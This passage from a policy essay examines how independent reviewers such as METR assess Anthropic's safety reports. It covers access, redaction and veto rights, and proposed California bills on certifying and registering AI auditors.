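METR's need for access is a more serious problem than money. Anthropic chooses whom to let in, and METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A reviewer might therefore soften its criticism without anyone asking it to. METR's blunt verdict in May suggests it has not, but readers have to infer this from its published work.

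Anthropic's power over the text has varied. It could edit the September summary and veto the October review. In November METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The Japanese report's headline indicates that Anthropic has no veto over publication under the new arrangement. This is an important improvement, even though Anthropic did not use its veto in October, because it is hard to know whether published reviews are typical when a company can block others. A right to redact is less dangerous, but it can still weaken a critical conclusion by removing the evidence that would persuade a sceptic.

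METR does best at disclosing what was cut. Under its recent terms, it may reveal whether Anthropic made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. The November assessment is a good example of what Pozen calls a shallow secret, because readers know roughly what is missing, who removed it and why. Byrne's committee could use this disclosure to request specific material, but neither the committee nor anyone else could judge from it whether METR had interpreted the evidence correctly.

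Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it had expected in November, but that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. Midway through the review, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic has publicly called for a slower pace, so it owes people an explanation for dropping the check, and they can ask for one only because METR mentioned it.

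Even an unredacted report contains only what its authors thought to include. In its February Risk Report, for example, Anthropic overlooked the contractor platforms where its biology filters were off. Reviewers with an employee's access have some chance of finding such a gap themselves.

Two California bills from 2025 address who the reviewers are. State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, as introduced, would have the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models. A developer sued over an injury or property damage could use its certificate as a defence. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors for misconduct.

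SB 813 would add public vetting of reviewers and give developers a reason to seek them out. But if the state designated several organisations, a developer could look for the most lenient one, whose certificate might then protect it in court. AB 1405 would help by giving people somewhere to complain. But a useful complaint requires someone outside the company to recognise a bad audit, which is very difficult if the auditor publishes a verdict and the developer redacts the evidence behind it.
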